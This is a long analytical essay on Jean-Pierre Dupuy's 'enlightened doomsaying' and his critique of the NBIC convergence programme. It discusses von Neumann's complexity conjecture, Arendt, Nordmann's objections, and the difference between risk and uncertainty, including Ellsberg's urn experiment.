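# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying and the NBIC convergence programme

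## The 2002 convergence programme and Dupuy's response

Enlightened doomsaying (in French, *catastrophisme éclairé*) is the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's proposal to treat a future catastrophe as real and fixed so that people act to prevent it. It starts from the observation that people who know a disaster is coming often do not believe it, and do nothing until it arrives. Dupuy set out the general idea in a 2002 book. From 2004 he published a series of papers on NBIC convergence, the planned merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was promoting as a way to improve human performance. Dupuy thought that its engineers would end up making things they could not control, and that the usual methods of weighing risks were no help in judging the merger.

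### What the NSF promised

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Biotechnology works with living cells and their genes, and information technology with data. Cognitive science studies how minds perceive, learn and reason and, unlike the other three, makes nothing by itself. The NSF wanted to plan for all four together because progress in any of them helps the others. Nordmann (2004) explains how in *Converging Technologies*, a report for the European Commission. Nanotechnology gives biologists finer probes and sensors. Living cells have ways of recognising one another and of carrying molecules to a target, which nanotechnologists can borrow. Computers model processes in both fields that nobody could work out by hand.

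One of Nordmann's examples is an artificial hand under development at Lund University in Sweden. The wearer would control it through electrodes in the muscles or chips in the nervous system, and sensors in the hand would convert the texture of a surface into stimuli for the brain. The project involved hand surgeons, physiologists, solid-state physicists and cognitive scientists. In the first experiments, patients had learned to move a virtual hand with brain signals.

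The NSF and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop in December 2001. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both of the NSF, edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, published in June 2002. Contributors predicted direct links between brains and machines that would change factory work, control cars and ensure military superiority. One imagined a sixth sense, the "GULP sense" (for Giant UpLoad Process), that would let a person take in a whole book at once and have its contents ready for use. In *Convergence Research for Universal Processes*, Roco (2024) counts about thirty such visions, with a horizon of twenty to thirty years.

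The boldest claims were about society as a whole. Dupuy (2004), writing in the French engineering journal *Annales des Mines*, lists universal material and spiritual well-being, world peace, inexhaustible energy and an end to worry about the environment. He also cites the forecast of a change of civilisation, and the conjecture that humanity might become something like a single distributed brain, joined by new links across society. Dupuy is a hostile reader, but the passages that Nordmann's group reprinted word for word are almost as bold, and two of them are hard to reconcile. In one, the contributors expect a wide consensus on ethical, legal and moral issues to form as the work goes on. In the other, they allow that wholly new ethical principles may govern the areas where technology changes most, such as brain implants and cloning. If technology does bring new principles, nobody today can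 say what standard people will later use to judge the results.

Dupuy stresses Bainbridge's private commitments, describing him as a sociologist of religious sects who campaigned in his spare time for transhumanism. Transhumanists want to move beyond the human species as it is, some of them by copying minds into computers. Bainbridge's commitments are evidence of one editor's views, but much weaker evidence of what the agencies wanted or what the laboratories were doing.

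Public debate in those years was mostly about accidents. Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had done much to make nanotechnology famous, had imagined tiny machines that copy themselves, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had popularised the fear of them. In the "gray goo" scenario, a programming error lets the machines multiply until they have used up the carbon in all or part of the biosphere. Dupuy accused scientists of double talk, saying they promoted Drexler's grandest prospects to funders but claimed modest aims when critics asked about the dangers. He cites Michel Lannoo, a senior physicist at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, who wrote in 2002 that he had bought twenty-five copies of Drexler's book so that everyone in his laboratory would read it. By 2004, according to Dupuy, the French nanotechnology lobby thought it good form to mock Drexler as unserious.

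One physicist's book order is weak evidence about a whole profession, but Dupuy's argument does not depend on gray goo. He was worried about a deliberate loss of control. He argued that engineers in the converging disciplines will build complex structures to find out what the structures can do, and will count it a success when the result surprises them.

### The authors and the order of their texts

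Dupuy had studied at the École Polytechnique, the elite engineering school near Paris, and held the rank of *ingénieur général des Mines* in the state's corps of engineers. In 2004 he was teaching philosophy at the École Polytechnique and at Stanford, and sat on the Conseil général des Mines, the corps's senior council. According to the biographical note to Dupuy (2006), *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies*, he also founded the CREA, a research centre for applied epistemology, and ran it until 1999. Alexei Grinbaum, his co-author on the most detailed of the papers, is a physicist and philosopher who was then also at the École Polytechnique. Their paper reached at least some of the people it was about. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended it in a post titled *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful*, though the post's writer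 admitted not having read all of it.

*Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, published in 2002, predates Dupuy's case against NBIC and deals with catastrophe in general. Its examples range from earthquakes to Chernobyl, and Dupuy argues that the distinction between natural and industrial disasters is blurring. He wants an ethics for the sake of the future, which he thinks requires a new account of time. Matthew Childs, who reviewed the English edition in *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, places the book in the tradition of the philosopher Henri Bergson and the social critic Ivan Illich. In a later essay, *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy again writes of several catastrophes that, separately or in combination, could make the human race disappear.

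The article in the *Annales des Mines*, which deals directly with nanotechnology and NBIC, came out in February 2004. Dupuy and Grinbaum's joint paper, *Living with Uncertainty*, followed in the philosophy journal *Techné*; the issue is dated spring 2005, though scholars usually cite the paper as 2004. In 2007 Dupuy published "Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics", which extends the argument to the ethics of nanotechnology as a field. The book did not appear in English until November 2022, when Michigan State University Press published M. B. DeBevoise and Mark Anspach's translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe: Toward a Theory of Enlightened Doomsaying*.

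Neither the *Annales* article nor the joint paper cites the 2002 book. Dupuy and Grinbaum cite articles that Dupuy published between 1989 and 2000 for their theory of time, and his *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000) for the history of computing. So the diagnosis of NBIC, including its account of engineers who aim at surprise, comes from the papers of 2004 and after, while the book contributes the general view of catastrophe, precaution and time. The joint paper combines the two under a different name, ongoing normative assessment, in which people keep revising both their image of the future and the norms by which they judge it.

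### Jonas's problem

Dupuy takes the underlying problem from Hans Jonas, the German philosopher who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas asked for an "ethics of the future", meaning an ethics practised now for the sake of the future. Dupuy and Grinbaum restate his problem roughly like this. The consequences of our technological choices may be enormous, so we have an absolute obligation to anticipate them, assess them and choose accordingly. But the power that makes the consequences enormous works by setting off complex processes, and nobody can foresee where those will lead. The reasons foresight is a duty therefore also make it impossible. This is a problem because moral philosophers generally accept that "ought" implies "can", which means that no one has a duty to do the impossible.

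They do not think the established schools of ethics offer a solution. Virtue ethics is concerned with character, but blameless scientists can still do terrible damage. In an ethics of duty, an action is judged by whether it conforms to a rule, but a society can follow good rules, including democratic ones, and still end in catastrophe. Consequentialists judge actions by their results and deal with uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes. Jonas thought this had become irresponsible. He held that we should focus on the worst case and make sure it never happens, because the stakes are so high.

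The paradox is less strict than Dupuy and Grinbaum make it. They first describe an obligation to "try and anticipate" the consequences, and a few sentences later an obligation to anticipate them. A duty to try is consistent with the principle that "ought" implies "can", because people can try. The contradiction arises only if they are required to succeed. The problem is still serious, since an honest attempt at foresight that fails may be no comfort if the damage is irreversible. Jonas's advice to guard against the worst case does not solve it either, because one has to know, at least in outline, what the worst case is. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that we need some way of relating to the future other than forecasting it or listing scenarios. That conclusion can still hold without the strict paradox, but defending it then requires showing that forecasts and scenarios do badly in this kind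 of case.

### The European report

The European Commission also wanted to respond to the NSF, and in December 2003 it set up a 25-member expert group led by the historian Kristine Bruland. The group delivered its report in July 2004, with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. Dupuy was a member and contributed a paper on complexity and uncertainty.

The group kept the idea of convergence but rejected the NSF's goal. It argued that technologies converge when they help each other towards a common aim, and that this aim is open to choice. "Improving human performance" is one possible aim and "battlefield domination" is another; the group cited an institute at MIT where 44 professors were working on a high-tech battlesuit for soldiers. It wanted Europe to set its own aims deliberately, with social scientists and the public taking part from the start, and suggested natural language processing,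 the treatment of obesity and intelligent housing. It also asked for a strict line between military ambitions and European research. In what became the report's best-known idea, Nordmann says researchers should engineer *for* the mind and the body, for instance by improving the surroundings in which people make decisions, rather than engineer the mind and the body themselves.

Some of this is close to what Dupuy was asking for. In his *Annales* article of February 2004, the month of the group's first formal meeting, he dismissed a moratorium on research as naive and doubted that law could do much in the short term, since any regulation would have to be worldwide. He thought the best one could hope for was to keep pace with the technology, and if possible stay ahead of it, through impact studies and permanent monitoring. The group's recommendations include social research alongside the laboratory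 work and a permanent observatory to assess convergence research in real time.

The group was more cautious on the point that mattered most to Dupuy. Its members agreed that genuine novelty may require researchers to relax their control, and that unknown properties may bring unknown dangers. They wrote that research needs monitoring and constraint to the extent that it really does aim to produce the unpredictable. But they left it to philosophers of science to find out how far engineers draw on theories of complexity and self-organisation, and whether those theories help them make new things. Dupuy, himself a member of the group, treats these questions as settled. The group also asked whether prudent foresight is adequate to "troubling metaphysical uncertainties", but declined to answer at so early a stage.

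People came to see the report's approach as the official European one, but several Commission officials kept promoting ideas about convergence that had little to do with it, according to the *Final Report Summary* of CONTECS on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects.

### What became of the programme

Roco judges that most of the thirty or so visions of 2002 "are in development now or have become reality". He cites the personal advisers in the original forecast, which he says became smartphones and AI systems. He is assessing his own forecasts, and does so generously, since "in development" can describe either a product two years from release or a speculative project that still has funding. He does not go through the visions one by one.

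His account of the institutions is more solid. Research agencies in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea took up convergence between 2002 and 2007. It became a general priority at the NSF after a 2013 study that covered more than sixty countries, and the NSF now runs "Convergence Accelerators". The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025) reports that governments around the world are setting up "convergence spaces", institutions and programmes that bring disciplines, equipment and skills together. Convergence originally meant the merger of four named technologies, but it has become a way of organising research, and the term is now too broad to identify a particular programme. Roco now treats it as a strategy for reaching a common goal in any complex system, and he finds its characteristic cycle in whirling fluids, dividing cells and Brancusi's sculpture *Endless Column*.

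This does less harm to Dupuy's case than one might expect, because he and Grinbaum say they are mainly interested in the ideas that drive the technology, and that these ideas have ethical effects whether or not anyone ever builds the machines. The argument therefore does not depend on the NSF's forecasts being right. This also makes it harder to test, since a failed prediction about nanomachines cannot count against it and a successful one gives it little support.

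Dupuy and Grinbaum begin their assessment by identifying what the programme assumes about nature and control, and they trace these assumptions to John von Neumann's work on automata in the 1940s. They then ask whether risk calculation, or the precautionary principle that was meant to improve on it, can be applied to a technology built on such assumptions. They conclude that neither can, and propose forming an image of the future and announcing it, so that people who take that future as fixed will act on it now.

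## Finding what the programme assumes about nature and control

People often trace nanotechnology back to a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman said that the principles of physics don't rule out moving things atom by atom. Dupuy and Grinbaum think this idea can't be the full explanation, since chemists have been rearranging atoms for at least two centuries without needing a new philosophy. They argue that NBIC convergence gets its unity, and its new ethical problems, from a set of beliefs about what the world is like. They call this a metaphysical research programme, a term they take from the philosopher of science Karl Popper.

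Popper held that every line of research rests on general ideas about the structure of the world that no experiment can refute. Atomism was such an idea for some two thousand years, until chemists and physicists found ways to test it. He gave philosophers the job of identifying these ideas and criticising them by argument. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that scientists who deny having any metaphysics only hide it, and that it is probably bad or inconsistent.

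Dupuy has adopted Popper's phrase "metaphysical research programme" (Goffi, 2022). He applies it to engineers, who have aims as well as beliefs. A critic can therefore object that their aims are undesirable, even where nobody can show that their beliefs are false.

### Von Neumann's conjecture

Dupuy and Grinbaum trace the programme to a lecture that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in 1948. Cybernetics, the new study of control and communication in machines and living things, dominated the discussion there. Two of its leading figures, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, had shown that a network of formal neurons, simple on-off units loosely modelled on nerve cells, can compute any behaviour that has an unambiguous description in a finite number of words.

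Von Neumann thought this remarkable, but he asked whether anyone could in practice describe our most complex behaviour in that way. We can define what it means to recognise the same triangular shape in two drawings that differ in size and position. But he suggested that the simplest description of our general ability to see visual analogies might be a description of the network that produces it.

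Von Neumann conjectured that above some threshold of complexity, an object's structure becomes simpler than any description of what it does. The reverse is true of an ordinary thermostat, whose function takes one sentence to describe and whose wiring takes longer. An engineer could not design an object above the threshold by working back from its desired function, because nobody could write that function down.

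John von Neumann conjectured that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can only produce things less organised than themselves, while those above it could build automata more complex than they are. He expected that the builders of automata would soon be as helpless before their creations as we are before complex natural phenomena.

This leads Dupuy to describe engineers who aim to be surprised. He calls their method bottom-up, meaning that they start with a complex structure, either taken from nature like the brain or built like an artificial neural network, and only then look for its uses. Anyone who wants to make life has a special reason to welcome surprises, because living things keep producing novelty and an artificial organism that never did would be a poor copy. Dupuy therefore says we must update the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, because people will lose control of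 their creations "by design" rather than by accident.

Dupuy already sees the new attitude in genetic algorithms, the example he gives in his 2006 paper. Programmers fill a sort of primordial soup with computer programs and let the better performers reproduce more. After many rounds, they have programs that perform very well, but they cannot explain why.

The example supports only part of his claim. The programmers choose the measure of performance before they start, so the function still comes first and they search for a structure that fulfils it. They have given up understanding how the result works, which is a real loss, but they still decide what it is for. The conjecture also supports only part of the claim, because it concerns a complete description of what something does, and engineers can often guarantee one property of a system without one. For example, programmers cannot say in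 advance which moves a strong chess program will play, but they can make sure it never plays an illegal one.

Dupuy and Grinbaum's other examples do not fill the gap in their argument. They quote *The Economist* as saying that engineers will not know how to make nanomachines until they start building them, but that ignorance might shrink with practice. They also cite scientists in Israel who in 2003 built transistors from carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms), using DNA as a template to determine where the nanotubes would sit. The scientists were using a self-organising material to get a predictable result, and Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves write in this passage that we are taking "more and more control" of living materials.

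The case is stronger for researchers who say openly that they want to make life from scratch. Dupuy (2005), in *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse*, names two such organisations, the Center for Living Technology and the company ProtoLife in Venice. They want what they make to be somewhat unpredictable. But Dupuy regards them as the honest few, and says there is no doubt that the same metaphysics drives the field whether or not its members admit it. If silence supports this claim as much as an admission does, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

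### Knowing by making

Dupuy explains the attraction of such projects partly by Giambattista Vico's eighteenth-century theory that we truly know only what we can make or remake. McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, lived by something like this principle. He lost faith in the methods of neuroscience and turned to logic and model-building. His colleague Jerome Lettvin recalled that McCulloch would rather fail at creating a brain than succeed at improving the description of existing ones. One of the younger people around McCulloch at MIT was Marvin Minsky, who much later trained Eric Drexler.

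This gives Dupuy a historical link between cybernetics and nanotechnology. He needs one because elsewhere he says only that today's engineers are von Neumann's heirs "whether they know it or not". The link is awkward, though, because it runs through McCulloch, who worked from function to structure, a method von Neumann thought futile for complex behaviour.

Dupuy draws on Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) to explain what happens when people pursue knowledge by making things. Arendt distinguished making from acting. A carpenter who makes a table knows what it should look like and when it is finished, but people who act, in politics for instance, start something without knowing where it will end. She thought science had moved from making towards acting. Scientists once observed what nature offered, then set up experiments to provoke natural processes, and finally started processes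 that would never have occurred on earth without them. Arendt called this acting "into nature", and cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's remark that he was doing basic research whenever he had no idea what he was up to. She warned that some of these processes might be irreversible.

Dupuy finds a further assumption in the way modern science describes mind and life. Cognitive scientists want to "naturalise" the mind, or give it its place in the natural world, but they model everything in that world as a machine that processes information by fixed rules. Naturalising the mind has therefore meant mechanising it. McCulloch and Pitts applied the model to the mind in 1943. Molecular biologists soon applied it to life, and only later did some people propose that the laws of physics are themselves computable.

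Dupuy's main example is the futurist Damien Broderick, who describes early living things as "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers" that lurched about the earth, copying themselves and mutating. Programmers invented genetic algorithms in the twentieth century, but Broderick applies the term to organisms that lived billions of years ago. He then asks whether systems designed by human minds might skip "all this Darwinian wandering" and go straight to a successful design. Dupuy compares this to an act by the Swiss clown Grock, who found his stool too far from the piano and laboriously dragged the piano to the stool. Scientists were supposed to bring mind closer to nature, but have instead redescribed nature as a product of mind. Dupuy is amused that American scientists, who fought hard to keep creationism out of schools, are bringing back design with humans as the designers.

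Broderick is a populariser, and Britain's Royal Society had dismissed most of the contributions to the 2002 NSF report as closer to science fiction than to serious science. Dupuy thinks a critic should study such material anyway. He defines technology as technique together with the talk that surrounds and carries it, and says people dream of a science before they do it. Arendt had noticed that people first reacted to the launch of Sputnik in 1957 with relief at a step towards escaping the earth, as if it were a prison. Until then, that idea had belonged to science fiction.

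Quoting people is a reasonable way to find out what they hope for, but Dupuy's method has no safeguard against picking the quotations that suit his thesis. To show that Broderick's picture guides research, he would need evidence from laboratories or funding decisions, and one scientist's phrase about getting biology "to self-assemble" a device is weak evidence.

The redescription matters most when it is applied to people. Dupuy retells a story about the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, which he heard from his friend Heinz von Foerster. A man and his wife survived different concentration camps and found each other in Vienna, but she died about six months later. Frankl asked the widower whether he would want to create a woman indistinguishable from her, with the same memories and the same jokes, if he could. The man thought for a while and said no. Dupuy concludes that nobody loves a list of characteristics,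 however complete, and he fears that those who want to remake the world know its inhabitants only as such lists.

### "Playing God" and the golem

Dupuy rejects the religious objection to NBIC, which holds that human beings must not usurp powers reserved for God. According to him, the programme's promoters expect this objection from their critics and often call the taboo "Judeo-Christian". He thinks the label is wrong, because the gods who punish human excess out of jealousy are Greek, and in the Bible man is the co-creator of the world. He follows a line of writers from Max Weber to René Girard who hold Christianity responsible for emptying the world of the sacred, taboos included. Science continued this process, and Kant made it philosophically respectable by treating nature as a realm of causes without purposes, so nobody can now derive a moral rule from nature.

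So the engineers have no sacred boundary to cross, which worries Dupuy. He argues that a free society has to limit itself. Rousseau and Kant defined freedom as obedience to a law one has given oneself, but Rousseau also wanted the laws of the state to confront citizens from outside, as the laws of nature do, even though citizens know they made them. This comparison works only as long as people see nature as something outside them. If they come to think of nature as something they make to suit their wishes, everything that happens will reflect what somebody did or failed to do. Human responsibility then grows without limit, and people have fewer moral resources for exercising it. "How are we going to set limits?" Dupuy asks, and admits he has no ready-made solution.

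This worry is in tension with the one about control. If engineers succeed in building things that surprise them and escape them, the world will contain plenty that people do not control. Dupuy could answer that a runaway artefact is an obstacle but not a standard to live by. But on his own account nature stopped being such a standard long ago, so he needs to explain what more we lose when nature becomes artificial. His best answer is probably that people find it easier to accept limits they did not choose. That is plausible, but he does not argue for it at length.

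Dupuy avoids one common objection to arguments from nature because he does not claim that nature contains rules of conduct. Anyone who says a technology is wrong because it is unnatural has to show that such rules exist and that we can know them. People who think morality comes down to individual choice, or to rights that a society agrees on, will grant neither, so the two sides fail to engage with each other's arguments. But Dupuy does rely on a view of the human condition in which being finite and living in a world we did not make are worth preserving. Someone who sees those things as defects to repair can reject that premise too.

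Dupuy denies being a technological determinist and says we will always keep the liberty to set limits to ourselves. But in the same lecture he says that if von Neumann is right, there will "necessarily" be a social context in which the decision to make life from scratch succeeds, much as possessing the atomic bomb in 1945 meant using it. He tries to reconcile these claims by saying that we look like puppets of our creations only after we have crossed certain critical thresholds, but he does not say how to recognise a threshold before crossing it.

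Dupuy ends the 2006 paper with a thirteenth-century Talmudic tale that he learned from the biophysicist Henri Atlan. The prophet Jeremiah succeeds in making a golem, an artificial man. The tale treats this as the culmination of a long ascent in holiness and knowledge, not as a revolt against God, because Jeremiah can prove that he understands how man was created only by creating one. Vico later stated the same principle. But the golem speaks, asking Jeremiah whether he realises what confusion he has brought into the world, since people who meet a man or a woman in the street will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made that person. Jeremiah, who had not thought of this, asks what to do, and the golem tells him to unmake it. He does so, and concludes that we should seek the knowledge that would let us create a man but abstain from using it once we have it.

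The tale shows that Dupuy is far from wanting to forbid the science, and it shows what his kind of restraint requires. Jeremiah has already made a golem when he learns that he ought to abstain, and he can put things right because he can take it apart. Arendt's processes of no return can't be corrected this way, so the warning has to come before the first success, and Dupuy will need another way to deliver it.

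### Whether the problem is new

Philip Ball, a science writer for *Nature* whom Dupuy quotes at length, argued in December 2003 that nanotechnology raises no new ethical questions, because safety, fairness, military use and openness are questions for other fields too. At a seminar at the Royal Institution in London, people had seemed to think that manipulating matter at the atomic scale was unprecedented, and Ball took this as a sign of how little the public knows about chemistry. He wrote that people who work in nanotechnology know it is not a single discipline, but that even the funding agencies talk as if it were, so the public will want reassurance about its ethics anyway.

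Dupuy replies that Ball is wrong on both counts, because the unity of the convergence and the novelty of its ethical problems both lie in its metaphysics. But the two agree about chemistry, and Ball makes an exception for parts of biotechnology, one of the four NBIC fields, which he thinks do raise entirely new moral questions. Much of Dupuy's material, from cloning to the making of life, belongs to biotechnology, so to answer Ball he has to show that combining the fields adds a problem that biotechnology did not already have. His candidate is the engineer who aims at surprise, but the evidence for such engineers is weaker outside biology and computing.

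Ball's point also weakens the case for nanoethics as a field, since the ethics of nanotechnology can hardly be more coherent than nanotechnology itself. Someone who accepts this can still have a practical reason to want people to work on the subject, because a fast-growing technology deserves scrutiny. Dupuy needs more than a practical reason, since he says the problems themselves are new. Yet he also presents them as the outcome of a long history and relies on a passage that Arendt wrote in 1958. At most, he can claim that NBIC engineers now deliberately pursue what Arendt saw as a tendency.

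### Nordmann's "if and then"

A more damaging charge against much of nanoethics is that it deals in fantasy. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes writers who begin a sentence with a mere possibility ("if it should become possible to...") and end it by treating that possibility as something we must prepare for now. One of his cases comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute about four years later. The minutes extrapolate this rate of progress to reach nearly the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann observes that people discussing global warming, by contrast, first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then discussed what to do.

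He objects that this is credulous and that it diverts ethical concern, which is scarce. People who devote their concern to immortality or thought-reading machines have less left for implants that already alter patients' moods, or for new materials that may turn out to matter as much as plastics did. He also argues that we cannot coherently imagine an improved human being, only a bundle of enhanced functions. *From Nano to Quantum*, a 2025 retrospective, recalls that Nordmann and Arie Rip later asked for a "reality check" on technological promises before any ethical debate about them.

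Nordmann does not aim any of this at Dupuy. He credits Dupuy with the most forceful statement of the point about the bundle of functions. In a note, he says Dupuy does not care whether certain events happen in a remote future, because for Dupuy the catastrophe is already under way in our changing idea of ourselves. Nordmann says he fully agrees with this way of avoiding the "if and then". Dupuy and Grinbaum make the same reply when they say the ideas have effects even without the machines.

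The reply answers the charge of credulity where Dupuy is writing about present ideas. It does not cover his prediction that the nanotechnologists of the future will face an "inevitable temptation" to set off processes they cannot control, which is a forecast and so still open to the charge. The reply also does little to answer the objection that speculation draws attention away from other issues. Nordmann names new materials as one of the things it overshadows. Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that most of what nanotechnologists had achieved was in nanomaterials, where the problem is toxicity, but then return to the ideas. By 2022 the nano hype was "well and truly over", according to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, an editorial in the journal *NanoEthics*. That makes it more pressing to ask what effects the ideas had while they lasted, and Dupuy and Grinbaum's papers contain very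 little evidence on this.

In a later paper, *No Future for Nanotechnology?*, Nordmann (2008) raises doubts about Dupuy, mostly in footnotes. Dupuy seems to trust that engineers will manage to harness self-organisation, but Nordmann says this is not at all clear. He also objects that Dupuy treats the human condition as we now know it as the only conceivable standpoint. He compares Dupuy with the philosopher George Khushf, who likewise expects convergence to release nature's self-organising powers but welcomes the prospect. Khushf thinks ethics can develop along with the technology, much as a child turns rules imposed by adults into a way of living. He and Dupuy describe the programme in similar terms but reach opposite verdicts, so the description alone is not enough to decide whether to go ahead.

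Nordmann suggests that Dupuy leave out the future, describe the paradise on earth that nanotechnology aims at, and ask readers whether they really find it enticing. This simpler argument needs no forecast or theory of complexity, but it leaves Dupuy with no reply to readers who do find that paradise enticing.

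## Checking whether risk assessment can be applied

While Dupuy was working on his *Annales* article, the French research ministry published a brochure on the "nanoworld". The ministry admitted that nanoscience has risks, and said people should weigh them against its immense benefits for health and the environment. In *Les rêves de la raison*, Dupuy (2004) complains that nobody had weighed the two. The ministry simply trusted its readers to conclude that the benefits were far greater.

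Dupuy accepts that somebody should study the risks. But he thinks risks are only one of many kinds of effect, and certainly not the most important. He also thinks the methods for calculating risks don't work on most of the other kinds.

### Three conditions for a risk

On Dupuy's definition, something counts as a risk only if it meets three conditions, as a flood does. It must be a possible event that is clearly harmful. Somebody must be able to give it some degree of likelihood, which need not be a probability. And there must be a population that might suffer the harm and whose preferences (economists call them "utilities") measure how bad it would be.

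Dupuy then applies these conditions to the NSF's promise of a change of civilisation. He doubts that anyone can say whether such a change would be good or bad. People still argue about whether the adoption of farming was good, even though they know its consequences. Nor can anyone say how likely the change is, since nobody has settled what would count as one. On preferences, Dupuy says only that no sensible person would try to add up the gains and losses over the whole population. He does not add that the programme aims to alter the people whose preferences would be used to measure those gains and losses, so the total might depend on whether they are asked before or after.

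"A change of civilisation" is a slogan, though, so it is easy to argue that risk assessment can't be applied to it. Many of the specific effects it covers, such as a brain implant failing or a factory no longer needing its workers, are clearly good or bad, and the likelihood of some can be roughly estimated. Dupuy calls dividing the change up this way a trap. He says that because the technologies converge, their effects also form a system, which the assessor must trace first. That is reasonable, but he classifies the effects without tracing how one leads to another.

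Dupuy blames the poor state of the debate partly on scientists' double language. Lannoo and his twenty-five copies of Drexler are one example. Scientists also say that the genome contains the essence of a living being, but then say that DNA is a molecule like any other and isn't even alive. They say that genetically modified crops will end world hunger, but also that people have been doing genetic engineering since the Neolithic. A group of European research centres took the name NanoToLife, short for "Bringing Nanotechnology to Life", which can mean either getting nanotechnology going or using it to make living things.

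Lannoo is the only person Dupuy names as a source for these statements, so the scientists who boast may not be the ones who plead modesty. Both statements in a pair can also be true, since DNA is a lifeless molecule and matters enormously. The mistake is to use one statement to estimate the benefits and the other to estimate the dangers. A technology powerful enough to deliver the fabulous benefits could probably also do a good deal of damage, and a calculation that leaves this out is biased.

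### Effects on power

Dupuy sorts the effects that risk analysis does not capture into five classes. They concern power, our relation to nature, our relation to knowledge, the possibility of ethics, and the categories we use to tell living things from lifeless ones and from artefacts. All but the first follow from the mechanised picture of the world that he finds in the programme.

The effects on power are more concrete. A handful of firms may come to own the means of producing and reproducing life. Scientists and engineers gain influence over populations who mostly have no scientific education. Global inequality may deepen, and new kinds of poverty may appear when people come to depend on technology for things they used to do without it. Dupuy also includes the anger of people who have lost control over what they eat and the humiliation of scientists who have to run publicity campaigns to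 win "acceptability".

Dupuy thinks these effects are the real reason people oppose new technologies. But everyone in the debate, including the opponents, has some power at stake, so they all argue about risks instead. He also cites a more practical reason from Barbara Bordogna Petriccione. Under international law and world trade rules, a country can hardly oppose an innovation without showing scientifically that it threatens something like health or the environment. Objecting that a technology would change our idea of the human person would not succeed.

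Some evidence suggests that the public wants a wider debate. France held a debate on nanotechnology from October 2009 to February 2010. Patenaude, Legault and colleagues (2014) report in *Framework for the Analysis of Nanotechnologies’ Impacts and Ethical Acceptability* that some participants thought environment, health and safety were too narrow a basis for deciding what society should accept.

Dupuy goes too far when he says that these effects meet none of his three conditions. Deepening inequality is a harm with identifiable victims. Its likelihood is hard to estimate, but so is that of many things he would call risks. Some critics therefore broaden the meaning of "risk". Senjen and Hansen (2011), in *Towards a nanorisk appraisal framework*, speak of "societal risks" such as loss of privacy, and even of "metaphysical risk". Dupuy considered and rejected this approach because a word that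 covers everything no longer distinguishes one thing from another. This dispute about strategy matters less than his claim about uncertainty.

### Knight, Savage and two urns

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes independently distinguished risk from uncertainty. An event is a risk if one can work out its probability from observed frequencies, as insurers do with car accidents, and uncertain if one can't.

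Leonard Savage removed the distinction in the 1950s. He treated a probability as a fact about a person, revealed by that person's choices if they are consistent with one another. Someone who doesn't know how often an event occurs can still have a subjective probability for it, and can update it by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. All uncertainty then becomes epistemic, meaning that it comes from someone's lack of knowledge.

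Dupuy and Grinbaum use an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg to show that people don't behave as Savage's theory requires. Urn A holds ten red balls and ten black ones. Urn B also holds twenty balls, but the player doesn't know how many are red. The player chooses an urn, names a colour, and wins if a ball of that colour comes out.

According to Savage's theory, B can't be the worse choice. A player who thinks the probability of red in B is 0.6 should bet on red there, since any bet on A wins only half the time. A player who thinks it is 0.4 should bet on black in B, and one who thinks it is exactly 0.5 should be indifferent. But Ellsberg argued in 1961 that it is quite plausible to strictly prefer A, whichever colour one is betting on, and he found support for this when he surveyed a group of leading economists.

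Someone who would rather bet on red from A than on red from B must think red has a probability below one half in B. If they also prefer A for a bet on black, they must think black has a probability below one half in B too. These two probabilities add up to less than one. But every ball in B is red or black, so the probabilities must add up to exactly one, which means no set of subjective probabilities fits both preferences.

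The experiment shows that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, as Knight would have expected. But Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves call the preference for A irrational, and a Bayesian can agree and say that people make mistakes. The uncertainty about urn B is also clearly epistemic, because anybody allowed to tip the balls out could count them. The experiment therefore does not support the further claim that some uncertainty is objective, meaning that no amount of research would remove it.

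### Uncertainty that research would not remove

Dupuy makes that claim in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a talk he gave at Stanford in 2005. He starts with a die. Its fall obeys the laws of physics, so a being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict it. Dupuy still counts our uncertainty about it as objective, rather than mere ignorance, because we are finite and no research programme will change that. He says the catastrophes that threaten us are objectively uncertain too, but unlike throws of a die, each is a singular event with no run of similar cases behind it, so they fit neither of the usual categories of uncertainty.

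One of his three reasons is that ecosystems have tipping points. They can absorb a lot of damage, but beyond some threshold they change abruptly into something else. Far from the threshold, cost-benefit analysis is useless because there seems to be no harm to weigh against the benefits. Near it, the analysis is meaningless because the threshold must not be crossed, whatever the benefit. In a paper on climate change, Dupuy and Grinbaum distinguish tipping points from chaos, in which a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows into a huge error in the forecast. A tipping point is a property of the system and would exist however accurately the starting point was measured.

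Another reason is positive feedback, which can amplify small accidents early in the life of a technical system until they fix its direction. To people inside the system, the result looks like fate. The last reason is that it is logically impossible to predict an event that depends on future knowledge, because predicting the knowledge would mean already having it. If traders knew the day a financial bubble would burst, they would sell at once and it would burst now.

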